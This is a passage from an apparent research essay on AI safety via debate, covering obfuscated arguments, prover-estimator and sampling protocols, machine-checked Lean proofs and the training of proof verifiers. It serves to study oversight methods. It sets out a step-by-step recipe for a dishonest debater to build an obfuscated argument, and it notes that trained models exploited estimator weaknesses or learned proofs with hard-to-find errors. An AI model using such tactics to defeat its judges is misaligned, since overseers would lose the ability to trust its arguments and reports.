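- In their study of CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues also trained models simply to predict whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.
- *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes recover from an error inserted into their written reasoning and give the right final answer, without ever mentioning the error. They almost never did this with their own mistakes.
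- In *QEDBENCH* (2026), AI judges identified fatal errors in mathematical proofs but still gave the proofs generous marks. Here the model can state the flaw but doesn't give it enough weight.

When a flaw is small and local, strong models can usually explain it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a description of a real machine-learning experiment and a copy with one planted flaw. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed about 2% of it. Models often chose correctly when the descriptions came in one order but not in the other. In the order they got right, the more capable models' explanations identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time, according to an AI judge.

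In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between models. On difficult pairs of short answers, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with an explanation that supported them, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lower figure doesn't show that Flash's judgment was better than its explanations, since a model that guesses between two answers will be right about half the time.

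None of these studies tested a flaw spread over a whole book, which is probably harder to state. Debate experiments seldom fill this gap. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that researchers studying how to supervise AI have mostly checked whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge found the real flaw.

### Is pacing only a matter of taste?

A defender can reply that a flaw nobody can point to is only a matter of taste, and low agreement between readers supports this. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-written books of about 49,000 words on qualities such as engagement and surprise. Their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The paper attributes the low agreement to the task being subjective and the books being long, so part of the disagreement may come from readers losing track of the story.

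Experts seem to agree more about pacing in short stories. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) had three experts judge each of 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by AI models. Their agreement on whether the pacing was good was 0.39, on the same kind of scale. Few people would call coherence a matter of taste, yet the experts agreed less about whether the stories were coherent (0.27). GPT-4's answers about pacing agreed with the experts' majority verdict no better than chance.

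But the stories differed widely in quality. The experts approved the pacing in 94% of their judgments of *New Yorker* stories, compared with 61% for Claude 1.3, 53% for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-3.5. These differences alone would produce an agreement of about 0.38, even if the experts agreed no better than chance about the stories within each group. The result therefore shows that experts agree about extreme cases, but it is almost no evidence of whether they would agree about two novels of similar quality.

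The experts could also give reasons for failing a story, such as abrupt jumps in time, overlong descriptions, and events in an apparently random order. A critic can quote a description, and the judge can decide whether it is too long for its place in the story. Some complaints about pacing can therefore be supported with fairly short evidence, at least in a 2,000-word story that the judge can read in full.

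A slow mean response time is a real flaw with no short proof, so the defender is also wrong to assume that every real flaw has one. The number of pages a novel gives each event and the share of readers who finish it are matters of fact. The two sides rely on taste when they decide which of these facts matter and how much.

If the critic means that readers lose interest, it could propose cutting chapters 14 to 19 and predict that more people will finish the shorter version. Randomly assigning new readers to one version or the other would test this. Fong and colleagues warn that changing a story usually alters many of its features at once, so the result would not prove that pacing was the cause. It would still show whether the cut helped, which may be all the author wants to know. However, the evidence would come from the readers, and the judge could not get it by looking at any passage in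 the book.

If some groups of readers prefer the long version and others the short one, the defender is right that the verdict depends on taste. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a subjective task may have no answer that everyone would accept without criticism. They suggest that a critic can still help by listing possible complaints, so each person can pick out the ones they care about.

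## A long argument with an error that nobody can find

Suppose a defender argues that 8,051 is prime by claiming that 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 89. The argument can stop there because every composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root. All 88 steps must be right, but one is wrong, because 83 divides 8,051. That step is a witness of size one, and a critic can find it in seconds by trying every divisor.

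For a 617-digit number, the same argument has about 10<sup>308</sup> steps. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one step is wrong. A quick test can show that the number is composite, so both debaters know that the argument contains an error. The witness still has size one, and a judge could check it with a single division. But to find it, the critic would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of doing that for its security.

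### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe how human debaters ran into the same problem with ordinary questions. People debated physics problems, such as how a ball on a string would move, in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often produce an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that contains an error which neither debater can locate. The method is roughly as follows:

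1. Choose a subclaim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer, and the opponent can't tell which. An opponent who has to guess between these two possibilities at each of ten steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of tracing the error to its source. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, so the argument takes little effort to produce.

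### Why the judge cannot recognise one

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, to illustrate the judge's difficulty. The honest debater says the number is composite because a certain test gives that result. To show that the test is reliable, this debater offers a lemma and argues that the lemma implies the test is correct. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, picks some number *X*, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048.

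The honest debater can only reply that one of these two claims must be false. A debater who could always tell which range contained the factor could factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 halvings. But the dishonest debater can reply to the honest proof in the same way, by saying that either the lemma is false or it doesn't make the test correct, and that it is hard to say which.

However far the debate continues, the judge sees one side defending a step and the other saying the step has a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so the judge can tell them apart only by checking enough steps to have a good chance of finding the error. A judge with time to do that wouldn't need a debate, because each side could write out its whole argument for someone to check.

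Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof about a test is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is some evidence that the proof is correct.

In the physics debates, the honest debater had no such explanation. Honest arguments also became long, and one mistake could ruin them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two arguments for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. On individual claims, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

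The judge also can't insist that debaters give the reasoning that led them to their answer. An expert may rely on intuition from many examples, and a version that a layperson can follow may be much longer and have a different structure. The expert can therefore be right, and justifiably confident, without being able to find an error in a long argument written for laypeople.

### A proof that a machine can check

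When a machine can check every step of an argument, nobody has to guess whether it contains an error. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

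Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. A person who read one per minute, forty hours a week, would need about 12 years to read them all. If one had been wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a run in which the same checker took under 28 minutes.

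A checker can have bugs too, and Lean has had one that could let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, though those formal proofs rely on set theory.

Nobody has to understand an argument to check it in this way. Two days after the release, machines had already checked the original proof in full, but Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to it still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, and it also passed.

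### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of that theorem can pass every check.

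Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One of these papers claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary in the paper.

The statement can also be long. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim.

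A debate could help with this remaining question. A critic who thinks a statement is wrong can show the judge the relevant definition and a case where the formal and intended theorems differ, such as the three zeros. This witness is short, although finding it among 5,600 lines may take some work.

### Prover-estimator debate

Most arguments about plans, novels or research cannot be written in Lean, because their steps depend on human judgment. Slides for Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) describe a method that needs only a fixed number of human judgments. However, the honest debater must do about as much work as it would take to solve the problem directly. The slides leave obfuscated arguments for future work.

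*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, avoids asking anyone to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. The prover, who defends an answer, divides it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
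4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

The prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. The estimator makes an error when its new figures are inconsistent with its previous one, or when its last figure differs from the judge's answer.

Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten smaller claims in the next round, that round's estimate is wrong by about one point, so the prover has little to gain from an error that it can't find either.

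Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always produce probabilities good enough for this purpose. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single debate can still reach the wrong result. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

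### The stability condition

An honest prover needs protection from a dishonest estimator. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims, all of which must hold. The estimator can call the claim false by saying that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The estimator therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. This is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover gains little by objecting to any one of them.

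The *stability condition* limits this effect. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, let *z*′ be a random set of answers, and let *f* be the aggregation rule. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* > 0,

$$\Pr[z'_i\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[f(z')\ne f(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example, each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, but the verdict is always wrong, so *ρ* must be at least 10. With 1,000 subclaims, *ρ* would have to be at least 1,000. A smaller *ρ* means small errors about the subclaims can affect the verdict less. If the prover has no sufficiently stable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still protects against false claims.

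The condition was hard to state correctly. The 2025 version used the probability of each subclaim given the others, which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

An early attempt to train models with this method failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model and questions about long passages. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what this kind of training can learn. But models this small sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

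### Sampling the defender's answers

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol replaces the estimates with random sampling. The two sides agree in advance on an aggregation rule, a number of rounds *d* and a limit *ρ* on how sensitive an argument may be.

1. The defender states an answer, divides the question into subclaims, and says whether each one is true. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into the defender's stated answer, the defender loses.
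2. The critic calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors among the answers. If the result is above *ρ*, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The defender now has to defend its answer to that subclaim, starting again from the first step.
4. After *d* rounds, the judge answers the remaining question directly. The defender wins if its answer matches the judge's, and the critic wins if it doesn't.

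The critic has to understand the structure of the argument, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing the defender's answers would change the verdict. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have:

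$$\operatorname{fbs}_z(f)=\max\Big\{\sum_B w_B\;:\;w_B\ge 0,\ \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{for every } i\Big\}.$$

If no blocks overlapped, this would simply be the number of blocks. Fractional weights allow for blocks that do.

The same number has a second definition, which gives the critic its probabilities. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and make the overall total as small as possible:

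$$\operatorname{fbs}_z(f)=\min\Big\{\sum_i t_i\;:\;t_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

The critic picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the defender's overall answer is wrong, correcting all its false answers would change the verdict, so the subclaims it answered falsely form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a weight of at most *ρ*, so the critic has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a subclaim that the defender answered falsely.

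Under a "most" rule, a conclusion stands if more than half of the papers support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and the defender says that 400 support the conclusion. The conclusion fails only if at least 100 of those 400 answers are false. The 400 papers split into four groups of 100, and each group is a sensitive block, so the sensitivity is at least 4. Giving each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100 gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the weights add up to 4, so the sensitivity is also at most 4. If the conclusion is wrong, a critic who picks one of the 400 papers at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that the defender got wrong.

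Under the **"all" rule**, all 600 papers must support the conclusion. If the defender says they do, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so every paper needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 600. With *n* subclaims, the sensitivity is *n*. If one paper doesn't support the conclusion, the critic has a 1/600 chance of picking it.

Over *d* rounds, the chance of following a false answer all the way to the judge is at least

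$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer, so 191 debates give at least a 95% chance. If every claim has 600 subclaims, the full argument has 216 million final questions. Under the "all" rule, a single error among them would have a 1 in 216 million chance of reaching the judge in each debate.

An honest defender with a sufficiently stable argument always wins if it can answer every subclaim correctly. But it loses if it is caught in one false answer, even if the verdict doesn't depend on that answer. If 4 of the 400 answers are wrong and there is only one round, the defender loses 1% of the time although its conclusion is right. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one gives its guarantee for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

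### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under three assumptions:

- The debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.
- Every final question in the argument is different.
- At every division into subclaims, the fractional block sensitivity is at least *ρ*.

To reach the right verdict with an error rate of at most *δ*, where *δ* is less than one half, any method then needs at least

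$$(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

answers from a human. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and an error rate of 5%, this is 58. The bound applies even when an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument.

The proof considers how likely the method is to ask each final question. If it asks *m* questions, there is a set of answers whose reversal would change the correct verdict, but the method has at most an *m*/*ρ*<sup>d</sup> chance of examining any of them. If they were reversed, the method would usually get the same answers to its questions and reach the same verdict, which would now be wrong.

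Each assumption can fail. If every final question is the same, one answer settles them all. Lean avoids the bound because a machine can check a formal proof without asking a human about each step. Other methods could do better with some access to how human judgment works, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read a person's judgment like a program's code.

### Easy to show and hard to sample

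A flaw with a shorter witness can be harder to find by sampling. The table gives examples for 600 subclaims. The last column shows the lowest chance that one random pick will find a false answer if the verdict is wrong.

| Rule | Subclaims the defender says are true | False answers needed to overturn the verdict | Chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 1 | 1 in 600 |
| Most | 301 | 1 | 1 in 301 |
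| Most | 330 | 30 | 1 in 11 |
| Most | 400 | 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Most | 600 | 300 | 1 in 2 |

Under the "all" rule, a critic who knows where the error is can show it with one subclaim, the shortest possible witness, but a dishonest defender has only one false answer to hide. Under the "most" rule, a dishonest defender who claims that 400 of 600 subclaims are true has to hide at least 100 false ones among them. To prove the verdict wrong, the critic would need to show all 100, in addition to the 200 the defender has already conceded are false, but a few random picks from the 400 will probably find one. If overturning a verdict takes at least *b* false answers out of *n*, the sensitivity is at most *n*/*b*, so a longer witness guarantees that false answers are easier to find by sampling.

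This advantage disappears when the margin is thin, as the row for 301 shows, but a wide margin can make the second debater unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods by which a judge can check a single AI system's answer if changing a small share *ε* of the human judgments behind it would not change the result. The judge then needs roughly 1/*ε* human judgments, multiplied by further factors in some versions. If the result depends on every judgment, the judge may have to check them all.

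One of their own examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, shows how demanding the condition is. One bad passage among 600 changes the verdict. They suggest making such tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce the effect of careless answers, but it would not help with a single bad passage. If nine people judged each passage, changing five of the 5,400 answers, all on the same passage, would still be enough to change the verdict, and that is a smaller share than one in 600.

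### True claims that have only sensitive arguments

A defender can sometimes replace a sensitive argument with a more robust one. If only 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the defender might look for experiments or other evidence that doesn't depend on those papers. Brown-Cohen and Irving (*Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025) recommend independent evidence of this kind, but ask whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

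Many true claims offer no such choice. The claim that a 500-passage novel contains no two contradictory passages is true only if all 124,750 pairs are compatible. Its sensitivity is therefore 124,750, and the defender of a perfectly consistent novel would lose under any reasonable limit. The same is true of a plan that works only if every part does, or a proof that needs every step.

Dividing the argument differently doesn't help. A proof of 1,024 steps can be split in half ten times, until only single steps remain. Each division has a sensitivity of just 2, because both halves must be right. But over ten divisions this multiplies to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, so the critic has the same chance of reaching a single wrong step as if it picked a step at random.

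Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying we should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgment at every step and fails if any one of those judgments is wrong. The arithmetic supports them. If a judge is right about each of 600 steps 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is about 0.2%.

Debate could still fail to settle many important decisions, which Barnes and Christiano believe have no justification short or robust enough to check by sampling. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the original examples, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. The difficulty is to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, since it was always possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated.

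Barnes would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would know where to look for an error if there were one. The restriction does seem unnecessary in such cases. A critic that can compare every pair of passages in a novel doesn't need to sample them, and its failure to find a contradiction is evidence that there is none. The lower bound applies only to what a judge can conclude from sampled human answers, so it doesn't limit what the judge can conclude from evidence that a critic is good at searching.

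Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence. This approach would still not cover a long plan in which every step is necessary and requires human judgment.

### Training models to criticise proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language fall between these cases, because every step matters but no program can check them with certainty. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to search such proofs for errors. This *verifier* lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. If *s* is the score from a human expert and *s*′ is the verifier's, the reward for accuracy is

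$$1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that scores a flawed proof correctly, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The rise is not independent evidence of better criticism, because the meta-verifier's ratings also determined part of the reward.

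Checking a listed error is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether any errors it reported were real. If enough of the most severe criticisms were upheld, the proof received their score. If no attempt found a real error, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

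The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, this model tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. For the hardest problems, it produced many proofs and revised them until one passed 64 separate checks or it had done 16 rounds of revision. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

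Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if each check has a reasonable chance of finding an error. If the chance is 5% and the checks are independent, a flawed proof passes all 64 about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, as it might be for an obfuscated argument, it passes 94% of the time. Repeated checks by the same model are also likely to miss the same errors. A model trained to satisfy the verifier could therefore learn to write proofs whose errors are hard to find. Experts graded the final competition proofs and would probably have noticed such errors, but these proofs are short enough for an expert to read in full.

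## What taking turns adds when no short witness exists

Suppose an artifact of 500 parts is sound if the number of good parts is odd and flawed if it is even, so any proof of either verdict must include all 500. A debate can still settle the question while the judge reads only one part. The defender says whether each half of the artifact contains an odd or an even number of good parts. If the defender's verdict is false, one of these two answers must be false too, and the critic picks it. They split that half the same way, and after at most nine splits they are arguing about a single part, which the judge reads.

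That part is not a witness, because it settles the debate only when combined with the answers the defender has already given. If the defender's last answer is false, the defender's case fails, because an honest defender would never have reached that answer. If the last answer is true, the judge can trust the verdict only as far as the critic can be relied on to pick the false half each time.

### From one statement to many

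Irving and colleagues compare debates of different lengths with classes of questions. Let *q* be a question and *H* the judge, which they model as a quick procedure that answers "true" or "false".

| Statements | When the first debater can win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| One | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
| Two | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y* | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
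| A number that grows polynomially with the question | some *x* works for every *y*, given some *z*, and so on | PSPACE |

A critic who can point to two contradictory chapters needs only one statement to show the flaw. Other claims take two statements to test. Suppose a planner claims to have a plan that will work whichever of 30 possible setbacks occur. The planner states the plan, an opponent names a combination of setbacks, and the judge checks the plan against that combination. The judge checks only one of about a billion combinations, but if any of them would defeat the plan, an opponent who plays perfectly will name one that does.

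Each further statement moves the debate up one level. In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons that line loses.

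To prove that debate reaches PSPACE, Irving and colleagues use the textbook result that every question in that class can be written as a chain of "some" and "every" like the one in the table, with polynomially many links. Repeatedly halving a calculation shows why. A computer with 100 bits of memory has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible memory states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so any calculation it finishes takes at most about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. One debater states the result and the contents of the memory halfway through. The other says which half contains a mistake, and they split that half again. After about 100 splits, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

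The same method can check a count. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>100</sup>. The debater also gives the count for each half of the range, the opponent picks a half whose count is false, and they repeat this with the chosen half until only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime, so the final disagreement is about a yes-or-no fact even if the original count was wrong by only one.

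### Splitting a novel's total score

A disagreement about quality can become too small to settle. Suppose two debaters score each of a novel's 64 chapters from 0 to 10. The defender's total is 400 and the critic's is 350. Each debater then gives a total for each half of the book, and they continue with the half where they disagree more. The gaps in the two halves add up to 50, so the larger one is at least 25. If the disagreement is the same in every chapter, the debate goes as follows.

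| Chapters in dispute | Defender's total | Critic's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| 32 | 200 | 175 | 25 |
| 16 | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 43.75 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 25 | 21.88 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 10.94 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 5.47 | 0.78 |

After six splits, the judge has seen 24 subtotals and has one chapter to read. A witness would be far longer. Suppose the critic is right and every chapter deserves 5.47. If the novel counts as flawed when its total is below 375, the critic would have to show 59 of the 64 chapters to prove the novel is flawed, because each unread chapter could deserve a 10.

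But the judge now has to decide whether one chapter deserves 6.25 or 5.47. If the judge's scoring errors have a standard deviation of one point, the judge will side with the correct debater only about 65% of the time. Scoring the whole book would take more reading but be much more reliable, because independent errors partly cancel. The judge's total would typically be off by about 8 points, which is small compared with the gap of 50, so the judge would choose correctly about 99.9% of the time.

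One remedy is to use more judges. If their errors were independent, the average score of 18 judges would identify the correct debater about 95% of the time. Real groups may improve less, because their members can make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges on questions about science and technology. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly, even with more judges.

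A dishonest debater can also exploit a bias that judges share. If judges overrate chapters with battles, a dishonest defender can exaggerate the scores of those chapters most, and the rule of following the larger gap will lead the debate to one of them. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent instead chooses which half to follow. An honest critic with that freedom could steer the debate towards a chapter the judge is more likely to score correctly, though the gap there might be smaller.

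The judge could instead declare the final chapter too close to call. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit that a question can't be resolved, but only if they can justify that claim. Without this condition, a debater could avoid any difficult question by claiming not to know the answer. In the novel debate, a debater might justify the claim by showing that the judge's scores for the same chapter differ by more than 0.78 on different days.

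### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the least a judge has to read the *debate query complexity* (DQC) of a question. It is the smallest number of bits, from the artifact and the debate together, that always lets the judge reach the right verdict if the honest side plays perfectly. The debaters can write much more than the judge reads. For an artifact of *n* bits, the main theorem is

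$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a reference table. The table can depend on the artifact's length but not its contents, and its size must be polynomial in that length. According to the theorem, the questions in PSPACE/poly are exactly those a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

To show that so few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate, in which the judge would read everything and then follow a quick procedure. They then add a *cross-examination*, the method described earlier in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a mistake. Here the calculation is the judge's own procedure. If it has *m* steps, the judge reads at most

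$$\log_2 m+3$$

bits. For an artifact of a million bits and a procedure of *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, this is about 43 bits.

The proof in the other direction counts the places a judge might look. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous one, can reach fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> places. If ℓ is proportional to log *n*, this number is polynomial in *n*. The debaters can leave out any rounds the judge would never read, and a table of polynomial size can list what the judge does in every case. The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length with a reference table.

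By the same count, if the verdict can depend on every bit of a million-bit artifact, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Choosing bits at random doesn't help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 3 bits of an *n*-bit artifact.

These numbers measure how much the judge reads, and a bit can take much more work to judge than to read. In the cross-examination, the judge checks a step such as "both inputs are true, so the output is true". Whether a chapter deserves a 6 also has a short answer, but someone has to read the chapter to give it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how their results change when the debaters have limited ability, when they can't inspect how the judge works, or when the procedure relies on human judgments.

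### Pacing and tangled dependencies

Both theorems depend on three assumptions:

- The debaters can find the best move at every turn.
- Both sides accept an aggregation rule.
- The judge is reliable on the *leaf judgment*, the small question left at the end.

Tangled dependencies meet these conditions better than pacing does.

| Assumption | Tangled dependencies | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves | Easy to find an import that breaks a proposed order, hard to find the best order | A critic may sense a problem without being able to explain it |
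| Aggregation rule | Several precise measures, which can disagree | No accepted rule |
| Leaf judgment | A program can check whether one module imports another | Readers often disagree |

An honest debater can still miss the best move. In a debate about dependencies, the defender might fail to find a good enough order for the modules even though one exists. In a debate about pacing, the critic might recognise that a novel drags but choose the wrong half of the book to argue about. Both debaters can also miss an error in a long argument.

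The PSPACE theorem doesn't show that training will produce debaters who find these moves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on supervising AI should centre on learning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what debate would need before it could provide a sound training objective, including a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

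The difficulty with dependencies is choosing which rule to judge them by. In the study of Java projects that adopted coding agents, the density of smells fell while the number of unstable dependencies rose, so whether the code improved depends on the measure. Once the sides agree on a measure, they can split many counts as they would split a novel's score. For example, they can count dependencies by dividing the modules into two groups, then giving one total for dependencies within each group and a third for dependencies between the groups.

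Adding up chapter scores doesn't measure pacing, because a total ignores the order of the chapters. Irving and colleagues say that debates can combine considerations perfectly when the rule for combining them is simple, such as addition, but that it is unclear whether they can do so in general.

A better rule for pacing might have the debaters track a typical reader's state of mind through the book. They would describe that state after chapter 40, including what the reader remembers, expects and still cares about. They would then describe it after chapter 20 and keep splitting the half they disagree about. After at most six splits, the judge would read one chapter and decide how it would affect a reader who arrived in the state described. This method takes order into account, because a quiet chapter can affect a tired reader differently from one who has just read a chase scene.

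Readers' reactions vary, and Irving and colleagues point out that this kind of splitting fails for random processes. Suppose a typical reader's interest falls by 0 to 0.2 points per chapter, with an average of 0.1. A dishonest critic could claim a fall of 0.2 in every chapter. Each claim would be plausible, but over 40 chapters they would add up to 8 points instead of 4. An honest defender could object that a reader would rarely react so badly to every chapter. Irving and colleagues expect such replies to work in some cases but not in general.

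If the last question in a debate is about an import statement, the judge can check the answer with certainty. In a debate about pacing, the last question might be whether a chapter would lower a reader's interest by 0.1 or 0.2 points. People agree little about how engaging AI-written books are, which suggests that judges would often disagree on such a question. Asking several people would help only if their errors were mostly independent.

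So with an agreed measure, a debate about dependencies could work even when the evidence is long. If the measure is a simple count, a program could give the answer without a debate. But agreeing on a definition of bad pacing would still leave the other two problems.

### Demski and Shah on rebuttals

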